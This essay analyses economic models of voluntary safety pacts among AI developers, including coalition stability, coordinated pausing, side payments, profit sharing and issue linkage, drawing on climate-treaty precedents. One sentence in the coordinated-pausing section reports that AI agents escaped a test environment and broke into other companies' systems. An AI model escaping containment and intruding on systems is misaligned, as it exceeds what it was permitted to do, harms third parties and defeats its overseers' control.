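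| 4 | three together, one alone | 5.5 and 9.5 | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | all five together | 12.5 | 100% | 45% |
| 6 | five together, one alone | 13.5 and 25.5 | 80% | 32% |
| 7 | five together, two together | 16.5 and 27 | 72% | 24% |
| 8 | all eight together | 32 | 100% | 18% |

Foresight makes an even larger difference in big groups. Ray and Vohra prove that the largest pact always includes more than half of the players, and that in this model the combined payoff is more than a third of what full cooperation would bring. With a hundred developers and a single pact of three, the combined payoff would be about 2% of the full-cooperation level.

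### How fragile is the pact of five?

The pact of five holds only if a second developer would leave soon after the first. Until the second leaves, the deserter gets 16.5 a round. If developers again value the next round at 90% of the present one, a developer gains by deserting whenever the second departure takes four rounds or more. Companies that need months to notice a departure, argue about it and rewrite their plans might well be that slow.

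The exact sizes also depend on whether the third member of a pact of three stays, since it does equally well by leaving. Harstad assumes that it stays, and so does Ray and Vohra's simpler version. With even a tiny membership fee, it would leave, and the pact would shrink to two. A pact of four would then be stable, because a member gets 9 by staying, while a deserter would end up outside a pact of two with 6.5. The full pact of five would still fail, because a deserter could count on the other four staying together. One developer would therefore stay out and get 16.5.

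So a trivial fee reverses the results for four and five developers. But even with the fee, five developers end up with a pact of four, which captures 75% of the possible gain, compared with 45% for a pact of three. Foresight seems to be a good reason to expect pacts larger than three, but not to expect any particular group of five to hold.

### What Ray and Vohra assume about commitment

Ray and Vohra assume that signatures are binding, that pacts are closed to new members, and that a pact can't break up even if all its members want it to. They treat a developer that decides to stand alone as a pact of one, so it can't join other developers later.

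In the four-developer case, a developer that has committed to staying out gets 9.5 and the others get 5.5 each. A full pact would yield 32 in all, so the three could offer the outsider 14 to join and still have 6 each. Everyone would therefore gain from reopening the deal. Making such an offer at the start wouldn't have avoided the problem, because any of the four could have stayed out, and 32 isn't enough to give each of them 9.5.

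Ray and Vohra accept that if commitments are reversible, the parties may eventually reach full cooperation, but only after a stage in which some party stays out. Their example of a commitment that is hard to reverse is a factory built without pollution controls. A developer's refusal to join a safety pact is much easier to reverse, since a new chief executive could do it quickly, and this makes an outsider more likely to join later. But a developer could withdraw its signature just as easily, and the model's large pacts depend on members not withdrawing.

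### Short agreements as a threat

In 2016, Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad found a different way for a pact to discourage free riding, which Harstad also explains in his 2024 chapter. In their model, countries cut emissions and invest in clean technology. The pact sets emissions but leaves investment to each country.

This creates what economists call a hold-up problem. A country with plenty of clean technology can cut emissions cheaply, so its partners will ask it to cut more at the next negotiation. Each country therefore invests too little in clean technology when that negotiation is near. Under a long agreement this happens only in the final period, but under a one-period agreement it happens straight away.

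Suppose a country everyone expected to join stays out. The others could sign a long agreement without it, but that would lock in a smaller pact. If they expect it to return, they may prefer a one-period agreement while they wait. They then invest as little as they would with no pact, and the absent country suffers from the extra pollution. It does better to join at once, so the countries sign a long agreement and the short one serves only as a threat.

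Unlike the threat in a participation clause, this one can be in the members' own interest to carry out. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, gives the conditions. Let x measure how steeply the cost of technology rises compared with the cost of using less energy, and let δ be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. A pact of five countries can include all of them if

(9 − 16δ)/7 ≤ x ≤ 2δ.

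If x is too high, technology contributes little, and the threat of low investment doesn't keep countries in. If x is too low, a short agreement hurts the members so much that they would rather sign a long one without the absent country. With δ at 0.9, all five can stay in if x is at most 1.8. With δ at 0.5, x has to be between about 0.14 and 1. Pacts of two or three are also possible outcomes, so the large pact still depends on countries expecting it. Harstad suggests that likely members might announce a target size.

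The limit returns to three if the pact's length is fixed in advance or if the pact also controls investment. Eichner and Kollenbach add a second type of technology that countries can build quickly. Countries don't underinvest in this technology, so if it is cheap enough, the hold-up problem no longer sustains large pacts.

A comparable AI pact would set how fast capabilities advance and leave safety research to each developer. The hold-up problem might arise if a developer with better safeguards, or one that could earn enough from its existing models, had to accept stricter limits at each renewal. Short agreements would then most discourage research that takes years to produce results. But much safety work on current models takes months, so Eichner and Kollenbach's objection is serious.

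Long agreements are also harder to write for AI. Few developers would accept a limit for 2031 when they can't say what a dangerous AI system will look like by then. And the coalition model assumes that countries keep to the emission limits they have signed. It shows why they would join a pact, but for a pact to be self-enforcing, they also need a reason to comply.

### Promises that last until the next meeting

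Members can also use a pact to influence developers that never join. In Miller and Watson's model, updated in 2026, the members have no special technology or legal power. Their agreement matters only because it sets everyone's expectations about what happens next, including those of outsiders, and each player then does what is best for itself given those expectations.

Members can hold one another to promises they would otherwise break, because a member that breaks its word can get a worse deal in later negotiations. An outsider takes no part in those negotiations, so promises to reward it lapse at the next meeting, as threats do. When the members renegotiate every period, only a payment made before the next meeting can persuade an outsider to do more than it would anyway. With such payments, outsiders do more than otherwise identical members and end up with less, the opposite of what happens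 in the base model.

Promises to outsiders become more useful when the group renegotiates less often. A group of developers that met every week could hardly persuade an outsider that a reward would come in a year. A group that could reopen its terms only once a year would have a better chance, but it would react more slowly to a new danger. In Battaglini and Harstad's model, by contrast, the members' threat works only if they can choose a short agreement after someone stays out.

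### Coordinated pausing

The promises so far depend on who joins, but *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes one that depends on what a model can do. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or designing biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and similar models. Other developers would hear of the failure and pause work on similar models, restrict access to those already released, and stop publishing related research. Work would resume only after the model met a safety threshold, possibly stricter than the one it had failed.

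The proposal comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who makes sure that developers pause.

| Version | Who checks | What a developer faces if it carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | the public and whistleblowers | bad publicity |
| Pausing agreement | the other developers | a contractual penalty |
| Mutual auditor | one auditor that tests everyone's models | a claim for breach of its audit contract |
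| Required pausing | a regulator | fines and other legal penalties |

In the voluntary version, developers publish their test results and outsiders press them to pause if the results look bad. Alaga and Schuett like this version least, partly because a single developer that doesn't pause might cause severe harm. In the contractual version, developers sign a contract with one another, or each signs with a third party such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that could make pausing a condition of membership. A developer could still accept the penalty and continue.

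Alaga and Schuett considered the third version the best compromise between what would work and what developers might accept. Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests, tells the other developers if one fails, and decides when work can resume. This carries less antitrust risk than rivals agreeing directly to pause. In the long run, they wanted the law to require pauses, which would make the scheme regulation instead of a self-enforcing pact.

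A pause that happens only after a failed test should be easier to accept than a permanent slowdown. Developers give up little until the danger appears, and when they sign, none of them knows whose model will fail first. But the free rider problem returns as soon as a test fails. If pausing is like the full pact in the base model, each developer can raise its payoff from 12.5 to 16.5 by leaving when its restraint matters most. The scheme works better if the failed test also shows how close the danger is, because developers that agree on where the dangerous threshold lies have more reason to stop before it.

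The test result also has to be hard to manipulate. Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading developer might trigger a pause to hold back its rivals and that, if there are several auditors, a developer that has fallen behind might trigger one to catch up. They also leave the danger threshold undefined, although the promise depends on it.

Alaga and Schuett expect that developers might accept the burdens of their proposal only if they trust the auditor, find the tests objective and also see their main competitors join. They doubt that even this would be enough. Their proposal doesn't specify how many competitors must join. A minimum participation clause could set that number, but a developer outside the pact could still continue its work. In 2023, they thought the fear that China would catch up during a pause was overblown, partly because Chinese companies then had less reason to build frontier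 models. That argument is much weaker now that Chinese developers are roughly half a year behind.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two other companies' systems, and OpenAI paused its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Coordinated pausing was meant for a similar situation, and would have required rivals with similar models to stop as well.

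### What developers' own safety frameworks promise

Several developers have put conditions about their rivals into their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will handle dangerous models. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must announce the adjustment. Google DeepMind warns in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic promises in the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to delay development if it considers itself the leader and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

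The first two conditions mostly let the company do less if others do less. This could deter a rival that cares about the company's safeguards. In the base model, if a departure from the full pact made the other four drop from 5 to 1, the leaver would get 4.5 instead of 12.5. But a company that only *may* lower its safeguards hasn't threatened to do so, and the rival could reasonably expect it to keep most of them for its own protection. Such a condition probably does more to protect the company from falling behind than to stop others from doing less. One careless developer could also give all the others a reason to lower their safeguards.

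Anthropic's condition has a limit like the one Amodei described for the United States. If rivals promise nothing in return, the delay lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead.

To enlarge a pact, a promise would have to commit a developer to more effort if others also make more. In the base model, each of the five developers could announce that it will make effort 5 if the other four do. But if each waits until it sees the others making that effort, none of them starts. If each instead promises to begin as soon as all five have published the same promise, the pact takes effect with the fifth announcement. Together, these promises form a minimum participation clause and have the same weakness. If only four developers publish, they will be tempted to drop the condition and go ahead without the fifth.

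Axios reports that Anthropic called in June 2026 for a globally coordinated way to pause, and that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework able to slow development. Both are requests for a joint arrangement, but neither is a conditional promise that commits a company to a particular slowdown once a stated group of rivals agrees to the same.

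## Can side payments enlarge a pact?

Side payments can bring a developer into a pact without the threat that a participation clause relies on, which is that members will give up a pact they would rather keep. If a developer would be better off outside by 4, the members can offer it 4 to join, but the difficulty is funding that payment.

In the base model, a full pact of five yields 62.5 in total. Each member could get 16.5 by leaving, so keeping all five in the pact would take 82.5. However they divide the 62.5, at least one member gets less than 16.5 and has a reason to leave.

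Economists call a pact *potentially internally stable* if its members together earn at least the sum of what each would get if it alone left. Only such a pact can use payments among its members to keep them all in. In the base model, a pact of k members falls short of that sum by k(k − 1)(k − 3)/2. The shortfall is 0 for three members, 6 for four and 20 for five, so payments among identical developers can't enlarge the pact beyond three members.

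An outside sponsor, such as a government or a foundation, could add the missing 20. But the developers would keep both that payment and the 22 that the full pact adds to their combined payoff over the pact of three, so the sponsor would need its own reason to pay, such as the benefit to the public. The fourth member would cost the sponsor 6 and the fifth another 14. The fifth member raises total effort from 17 to 25, so paying for it makes sense only if the sponsor values each unit of effort at 1.75 or more. The sponsor would also have to pay in every round, because the members would have the same reason to leave once the payments stopped.

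### A core that cannot leave

Signatories can also finance the payments themselves. Carraro and Siniscalco showed in 1993 that such payments can attract more members, and sometimes every country, but only if some signatories commit to cooperating.

Suppose three of the five developers commit to staying in the pact whatever happens. They then pay the other two 4 each to join, which raises those two from 12.5 each to the 16.5 that either could get outside the pact. The first three keep 62.5 − 33 = 29.5, or about 9.8 each, compared with 6.5 each in a pact of three, and the other two gain as well.

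A larger industry doesn't lead the core to recruit more members. If a core of three brings its pact up to k members, each core member gains

k(k − 3)(7 − k)/6,

however many developers there are. This comes to 2 for a pact of four, 3.3 for five, 3 for six and nothing for seven. With ten developers, the core would therefore recruit two and leave five outside.

The arrangement depends entirely on the core's commitment. A core member that was free to withdraw could raise its payoff from 9.8 to 16.5 by leaving, so paying the others makes leaving more tempting than it was in the ordinary full pact. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, complains that economists who assume countries can commit not to withdraw are "shooting the problem dead". He has a point, because a developer could put money in trust or build a shared laboratory that it can't easily take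 back and still abandon the slowdown.

Recruits may also hold out for more. If each recruit binds itself on joining, the first needs only 10.5, which is what it would get outside a pact of three. Once it has joined, the second can ask for 16.5, which is what it would get outside a pact of four, so both would rather join second.

The core members can default on one another too. If one of the three kept up its effort but stopped paying, the other two could still keep both recruits by paying 4 each. Each would then get 8.5, more than the 6.5 it would get if the recruits left. The defaulter would get 12.5, and it can foresee this.

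The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, has a fund that compensates developing countries for the extra cost of complying. According to Barrett, the problem had been getting rich countries to cut their own emissions, and the fund changed it to getting them to pay for poor countries' cuts. He argues that payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation countries can sustain when they must enforce an agreement themselves. Finus reports a large backlog of payments under both the Montreal Protocol and the Convention on Biological Diversity.

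### When one developer has much more at stake

The analysis so far assumes that every developer values safety equally. Side payments can do more when one developer values it far more than the rest, because that developer loses a lot if the pact shrinks and can afford to pay the others to stay.

Suppose developer i values each unit of total effort at b_i instead of 1. Let B be the sum of these stakes over the s members of a pact. Each member then makes effort B, and a developer outside makes an effort equal to its own stake. Leaving aside the benefit from outsiders' effort, which is the same either way, member i gets:

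by staying: b_i·s·B − B²/2

by leaving: b_i·[(s − 1)(B − b_i) + b_i] − b_i²/2

Subtracting the second from the first gives its gain from staying:

b_i·B + (s − 3/2)·b_i² − B²/2.

Payments can hold the pact if these gains add up to at least zero over all the members, even if some of them are negative. The sum is

B² + (s − 3/2)·Σb² − s·B²/2,

where Σb² is the sum of the squared stakes. Since B is Σb, the condition becomes

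Σb²/(Σb)² ≥ (s − 2)/(2s − 3).

The left-hand side is the index economists use to measure market concentration. It is 1/s when all the stakes are equal and approaches 1 when one member has nearly everything. With equal stakes, the condition again allows at most three members.

If five developers have stakes of 7, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the index is 53/121, or 0.438. The condition for five members requires at least 3/7, or 0.429, so the full pact just passes.

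| | Developer with stake 7 | Each developer with stake 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No pact | 52.5 | 10.5 |
| Full pact, before payments | 324.5 | −5.5 |
| After leaving the full pact | 136.5 | 40.5 |
| Gain from staying | 188 | −46 |

The large developer's surplus of 188 covers the four small developers' combined shortfall of 184, with 4 left over. Without payments, no pact would be stable, because the small developers would leave any pact that included the large one, and the large one would want to join any pact they formed without it.

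The margin is thin, though. When the other four developers each have a stake of 1, the large one's stake has to be at least 6.74. Two equally large developers would each need a stake of more than 18. Three equally large developers can't meet the requirement at any size, because the index can't exceed one third when the three largest stakes are equal, and even a pact of four requires 0.4. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stand to lose about equally from an accident, they could hold a pact of three together but couldn't use payments among members to add a fourth. A government with a much larger stake might be able to.

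Payments can't hold together a pact of more than three developers when all have equal stakes, even if some do safety work more cheaply. When stakes are unequal, cost differences help if the developers with little at stake can do the work cheaply, because the developer with a large stake then gets more safety work for its money.

Finus and McGinty (2015), in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation* (final version published as Finus and McGinty, 2019), study this model with any mixture of stakes and costs. They find that very unequal members can form a stable full pact with large gains, especially if they can pay one another. This can happen even without payments if the members with the most to gain also have the lowest costs, because they then do most of the work themselves. But when costs are equal and only stakes differ, stable pacts without payments have fewer than three members, unless three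 happen to be alike.

### How to divide the surplus

Even when there is enough money, the members can divide it badly. Eyckmans and Finus (2009), in *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*, propose first giving each member what it would get by leaving, then dividing the rest in any agreed proportions. In the example above, dividing the remaining 4 equally gives each small developer 41.3 and the large one 137.3.

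This resembles the payments that Chander and Tulkens proposed, which also give each country a guaranteed amount plus a share of the surplus. But their guaranteed amount is only what a country would get if the whole pact collapsed, which is too little to keep it in the pact if the others would carry on without it.

In an example with four players, a to d, no pact is stable under the Shapley value, a well-known rule that pays each member according to the average amount it adds as a coalition forms. For instance, a pact of a, b and c earns 9. Player a could get 3⅓ by leaving on its own, b could get 2⅓ and c could get 1, so the pact earns enough to keep all three, with 2⅓ left over. But the Shapley value would give player a only 2⅓, so it would leave, while c would get 3⅓, far more than it needs to stay. Under the scheme of Eyckmans and Finus, this pact is stable, and the four players' combined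 payoff is 75.5% of what a full pact would produce. The best result from the standard rules they tried was 45.3%.

Eyckmans and Finus prove that the proportions in which members divide the surplus don't affect which pacts are stable. When outsiders benefit from cooperation, the scheme also stabilises the best pact that any payments among members could hold together, though this may not be a full pact. In a climate model with six world regions, the largest stable pacts under the scheme had four members.

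Other economists arrived at similar rules. McGinty (2007), in *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations*, divides the surplus according to members' benefits and costs. Weikard (2009), in *Cartel Stability under an Optimal Sharing Rule*, describes a class of sharing rules that stabilize every coalition that any sharing rule could stabilize, and finds that coalitions of dissimilar players can be large.

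Under all these rules, a member is paid more the better it would do outside the pact. A developer would therefore want to convince the others that it would do well outside and cares little about safety. The others can't easily check either claim. In the example with stakes of 7 and 1, there is only 4 to spare, so a small exaggeration by each of the four small developers could use it up.

### The fur seal treaty of 1911

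Four countries agreed on such a division in 1911. The northern fur seal bred mainly on American and Russian islands, but Canadian and Japanese ships hunted it at sea. The United States and Russia had the most to gain from ending that hunt, and Canada and Japan had to give it up.

The United States, Japan and Russia had signed an earlier treaty, the *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*, in 1897, but it couldn't take effect without Britain, which then handled Canada's treaties and refused to join. In 1911 Britain signed a treaty that paid Canada.

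*The Fur Seal Treaty of 1911* banned the killing of fur seals at sea across the North Pacific, with an exception for indigenous hunters in small boats. At the end of each season, the United States and Russia each had to give 15% of their sealskins to Canada and another 15% to Japan. Japan owed each of the other three countries 10% of the skins from its own small herd.

Canada and Japan had to stop hunting at once but would receive their skins only later. The United States therefore paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each when the treaty took effect, and could keep some of the skins it later owed them until it had recovered the money.

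The treaty also addressed the risk that a country owing a share of its harvest would avoid payment by not harvesting. The United States could suspend its harvest, but it had to deliver at least 1,000 skins a year to each of the two countries it owed, or advance each $10,000 in a year without a harvest. It could suspend these payments only if the herd fell below 100,000 seals. Russia and Japan could stop harvesting in the first five years, but in the last ten they generally had to take at least 5% of their seals each year.

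Paying in skins gave Canada and Japan a reason to want the herd to recover. Each seal their ships killed at sea would have reduced a harvest in which they now had a share. The treaty reinforced this incentive with naval patrols and a ban on importing skins from the forbidden hunt. The FAO report describes a clause on ending the agreement after a violation, but the 1911 text has no such clause. The treaty bound the four countries for 15 years, and after that until one of them gave 12 months' notice.

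Developers have nothing quite like sealskins to share. Everyone can use published safety research, so a share of it can't reward a member for joining. A share of profits comes closer, since a developer that slowed down would receive part of what its rivals earned in the meantime.

### What developers could pay with

The table compares some possible payments, assuming that competition law allows rivals to pay one another at all.

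| Payment | Who pays | When | What discourages hold-out or default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | The core or a sponsor | In instalments, after each period of restraint | A trustee holds the money and releases it after checking |
| Computing power | A developer or cloud company with capacity to spare | Month by month | The provider can cut off a member that leaves |
| Shares in profits | Every member pays the others | The members exchange rights at the start, and payments follow profits | Each member depends on the others' payments |
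| Licences to use a model | The leader | For as long as the licence runs | The leader can end the licence, and the recipient can resume racing |
| Matching funds | A sponsor | After a developer has spent its own money | Each developer's match depends only on its own spending |

Cash is the simplest side payment and the easiest to misuse. A developer paid in full in advance can spend the money on the race, while one promised payment later may never receive it. Paying in instalments limits what either side can lose. A developer can also use computing power it receives to race, unless the provider restricts it to safety work and can check how the developer uses it.

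Profit shares work differently because they change developers' incentives. Suppose each of the five developers in the base model gives each rival 10% of its payoff and keeps 60%. A unit of its effort is still worth 1 to it, counting its claims on the others, but it bears only 60% of the cost. Each developer therefore makes an effort of 1.67 instead of 1 and gets 6.9 instead of 4.5. A developer that refused to take part would get only 6.2, so all five have a reason to join.

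Raising the shares to 20% would bring each developer's effort to 5, as in a full pact. A developer that refused would get 10.5 instead of 12.5 if the other four kept their shares at 20%. But those four would then do better by raising their shares to 25%, which would give the refuser 16.5. The participation clause has the same weakness. An exchange on that scale would also be close to a merger. The model also makes the generous assumption that every benefit of safety is a profit that developers can share.

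Matching funds avoid hold-out because they don't need a pact. If a sponsor adds a dollar for every dollar that a developer spends on safety, the developer bears half the cost and doubles its effort. Across the five developers, total effort rises from 5 to 10 and the sponsor pays 5. But to raise each developer's effort to 5, the sponsor would have to cover 80% of the cost, or 50 in all, whereas sustaining a full pact would take 20. Developers would also have a reason to relabel ordinary engineering as safety work.

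*Self-Funded Pigovian Matchmaker as a Mechanism for De-Escalating the AGI Race* proposes a fund that needs no donor. An intermediary would arrange deals in which laboratories share data or computing power, charge them a fee based on the extra danger each deal creates, and spend the money on research into keeping AI systems under control. It would stop arranging deals for any laboratory that made them without it. As the paper acknowledges, the scheme would backfire if the research also advanced capabilities. This seems a serious risk, because control research and capabilities research often overlap.

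Members could also pay a deposit that they lose by leaving. Grabisch and colleagues find in an example that a cost of leaving can make a larger coalition stable. In the base model, a deposit of 4 each is enough to keep five members in a full pact. The deposits total 20, the same amount a sponsor would have to spend, but the members get them back if nobody leaves. A deposit has no effect on a developer that never signs, and someone outside the pact has to hold the money.

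### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

A leader could also share knowledge with a rival as a side payment. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two states racing towards a transformative form of AI. Each can pay for research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. Neither knows how many more discoveries it needs to reach the goal. The first to get there gains a lasting advantage, and the other suffers a lasting loss.

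In the deal studied, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the race begins again. While the deal holds, the leader is sure to arrive first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

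Cash can fail where sharing knowledge succeeds, though in some cases the reverse is true. If the leader pays the laggard to do nothing, its lead grows every year. Eventually the laggard is so far behind that it wouldn't race even without the money, so the leader can stop paying. The laggard anticipates this and would rather start racing before that point. The leader therefore expects it to quit and stops paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the deal collapses from the start. Shared knowledge avoids this by keeping the laggard close enough to remain a threat. Stafford and Trager mention another form of side payment, letting the laggard use the leader's models without learning how they work, but this would probably have the same weakness as cash.

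Sometimes the deal works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one of the paper's examples, both sides accept it when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it would rather try to win, and if it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share. Higher stakes can make the deal possible. With a smaller penalty for losing the race in this example, no gap works, because the leader has too little to fear.

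The leading American developers are almost level and may therefore be too close for such a deal. Chinese developers, roughly half a year behind, might be in the middle range, but the model measures the gap in discoveries and doesn't convert it to months. Knowledge is also worth less as a side payment if the laggard can already copy much of what the leader does.

The deal is also narrower than a pacing pact, because it takes one competitor out of the race but lets the leader continue to the goal as fast as it likes. With only two players, it can't show whether a laggard would stay out of a larger deal and leave the others to hold back. Adding recipients could take the leader little extra effort, since it can give the same discovery to several laggards, but it would lose some of its advantage over each of them.

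Stafford and Trager's precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet draft dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons. Other countries objected to a permanent division between those with the bomb and those without it, and the two powers added articles on sharing the technology. Some scholars doubt that the treaty was a trade of this kind. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have them, but alliances and security guarantees also helped keep the number low.

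Some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Sharing knowledge sustains the deal because it leaves the recipient able to race, but if the deal fails anyway, the leader faces a stronger rival than if it had paid cash.

### Helping the winner, or sharing the winnings

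In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised a transfer in the opposite direction. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. The developer that has fallen behind would contribute staff and computing power to the leader near the end of the race.

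Such a promise could make a race less dangerous in its last stretch, when a trailing company is most tempted to cut corners. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the rival qualifies and leaves the terms to be settled case by case, so little except embarrassment discourages it from breaking the promise. The rival also doesn't have to slow down in return. If several companies are about equally close to the goal, it isn't clear which of them should stop and help.

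Under a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits from AI, so the winner pays. The best time to sign is before anyone knows who will win, because a company that is confident of winning has the most reason to refuse. The promise can be a binding contract, so a court could in principle enforce it. But payment falls due only once the company has become extremely rich, when it could afford to fight the claim in court for years.

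The effect on the race depends on who receives the money. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster is 80% for five teams with full enmity. If the winner gives half its prize to causes that its rivals don't care about, the chance stays at 80%, because this halves the value of both winning and avoiding a disaster. If it divides that half among the four losers instead, the chance falls only to 73%. Giving them three quarters lowers it to 20%, and an equal split among all five teams lowers it to zero. To make the race much safer, a clause would therefore have to give each loser nearly as much as the winner, which is a lot to ask of a company that expects to win.

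## Can other benefits be tied to membership?

Side payments only move value between developers, and equal developers don't have enough to sustain a pact of more than three. Issue linkage ties the pact to a separate benefit that only signatories get, so a developer that leaves loses that benefit too. The benefit is usually a club good. Many people can use a club good at once, as with a public good, but its owners can exclude outsiders. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, gives the example of a golf course.

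According to *Back to Kyoto?* (Buchner, Carraro and colleagues, 2002), economists first brought linkage into environmental treaties to help unequal countries reach a deal. A country that lost on one issue could gain on another. Later proposals used linkage to discourage free riding.

### How large must the benefit be?

In the base model, each member of a pact of k developers gains (k − 1)(k − 3)/2 by leaving, so a members-only benefit must be worth at least that much to each member to keep the pact together. For a pact of four, this is 1.5. Each member then gets 9 + 1.5 = 10.5, the same as it would get by leaving. The fifth developer still stays out, because it gets 16.5 outside and would get only 14 inside. A benefit worth 4 is just enough to keep all five in, because it raises each member's payoff in the full pact to 16.5.

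Five benefits worth 4 each total 20, the same amount a sponsor would have to pay to hold the pact together. Tying benefits to membership is cheaper than paying members only if the benefits cost less to provide than they are worth to the members.

A pact of ten would need a benefit worth 31.5 to each member. Few fixed benefits are that valuable, but some benefits grow with membership. If each fellow member adds s to the benefit, a pact of k members holds when s is at least (k − 3)/2, which is 1 for a pact of five and 3.5 for ten.

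More ambitious pacts also need larger membership benefits. If each unit of effort were worth 2 instead of 1, signatories would do twice as much and every payoff would be four times as large. It would then take a benefit of 16, rather than 4, to keep all five developers in the pact.

### Shared research as the reward

In *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, Carraro and Siniscalco proposed linking an unstable environmental agreement to others that are profitable and stable. A country that refused to control its pollution would lose the benefits of joint research. They add in their 1997 survey that this works when little of the research leaks to countries outside the agreement.

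The members must also be willing to exclude a country. Buchner and colleagues tested this after the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, using a climate model with six world regions. The European Union, Japan and the former Soviet Union would offer the United States joint research if it accepted its Kyoto target. When members gained enough extra knowledge from one another, all four did better under this deal than under the existing arrangement, and none wanted to leave.

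But the three usually preferred to keep doing research with the United States even if it ignored its target. They gained more from the joint research than the United States did, and more than from US emission cuts. The threat to exclude the United States was credible for all three only in the period to 2010, and only at two of the six levels of knowledge sharing tested. The deal was also worthwhile for the United States at only one of those two levels.

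The same problem arises in the base model. Suppose each pair of developers exchanges research worth 1.5 to each of them. In a full pact, each developer gets 12.5 + 6 = 18.5. If one leaves and the others stop exchanging research with it, it gets 16.5, so the threat of being cut off should keep it in the pact. But the other four would each get 13.5 if they cut it off and 15 if they continued the exchange. If they continue, the leaver gets 22.5. A developer with an excellent research team could therefore be the hardest to exclude from the exchange.

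Buchner and colleagues also modelled research cooperation without emission limits. When the four regions cooperated, world emissions were about 13% higher in 2010 and almost 50% higher in 2050 than if the three had met their Kyoto targets. Dropping the targets explains part of the increase, but the research also raised emissions through economic growth by more than it cut them through cleaner production. A club of AI developers could have a similar effect if its members shared research that also advanced capabilities without agreeing to limit their pace.

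### Sanctions that pay the countries imposing them

In Nordhaus's climate club, members agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. A small tariff can improve the terms of trade of the country that imposes it, so members can gain from penalizing outsiders.

In one of his examples, the rich countries have a club with a carbon price of $25 per ton, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Joining would cost it $8.2 billion a year if the club had no tariff, but with a 4% tariff on outsiders it would gain $44.1 billion. The larger part of that gain, $36.7 billion, would come from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders, and it would also avoid $15.6 billion in losses from other members' tariffs.

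Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10%. No region joined without a tariff. At prices of $12.50 and $25, tariffs of 2% to 3% brought in every region. At $50, a tariff of 5% or more achieved over 90% of the possible gain. At $100, even a 10% tariff didn't bring in every region, because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price while the penalty for staying out doesn't. Across all the combinations with a tariff, regions joined 68% of the time on average. The rate was 88% for Canada, 70% for the United States, 63% for China and 45% for South Africa.

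These results assume that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus would change trade law to prohibit retaliation. But Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, argue that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible, since countries avoid imposing tariffs mainly because they expect others to respond in kind. Nordhaus also warns that the club could damage the world trading system, and presents it as an extended example rather than a specific proposal.

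### Why a small club can fail where a large one holds

If outsiders can retaliate or deal with one another, the value of joining depends on how many others have joined. Suppose signatories really do stop exchanging research with outsiders, while outsiders continue exchanging it among themselves. With each exchange again worth 1.5 to both sides, the payoffs are:

| Five developers | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets |
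|---|---|---|
| No pact | – | 10.5 |
| Pact of two | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Pact of three | 9.5 | 12 |
| Pact of four | 13.5 | 16.5 |
| Full pact | 18.5 | – |

Two or three developers would do better with no pact. But once three have joined, a fourth raises its payoff from 12 to 13.5 by joining, and a fifth then raises its own from 16.5 to 18.5. The pact therefore needs three members to reach its tipping point. *Trade sanctions and the stability of climate coalitions* similarly finds that sanctions can enlarge coalitions that are already large, but retaliation can destabilise small ones.

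A minimum participation clause can get the pact past the tipping point, and here the threat to abandon the pact if too few sign is credible. If the pact requires four signatories and only three sign, those three do better by giving it up, since they would get 10.5 each without a pact and 9.5 with one. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, similarly found that a credible threat of trade sanctions may sustain full cooperation if the treaty also has a minimum participation clause, and that countries then never have to restrict trade.

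### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaty, which every member of the United Nations eventually joined, is the leading example of such a design. It banned members from trading CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, with non-members. It also threatened restrictions on products made using ozone-depleting chemicals, although the members never had to impose them. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, the treaty's minimum participation clause took account of the tipping point. Ulrich Wagner found that the trade ban led countries to join because others had.

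Barrett argues that leakage made the trade ban credible. If members produced less while outsiders produced more, members would lose business and the ozone layer would get less protection than they had hoped. Refusing to trade with outsiders helped prevent this, so members had their own reason to enforce the ban.

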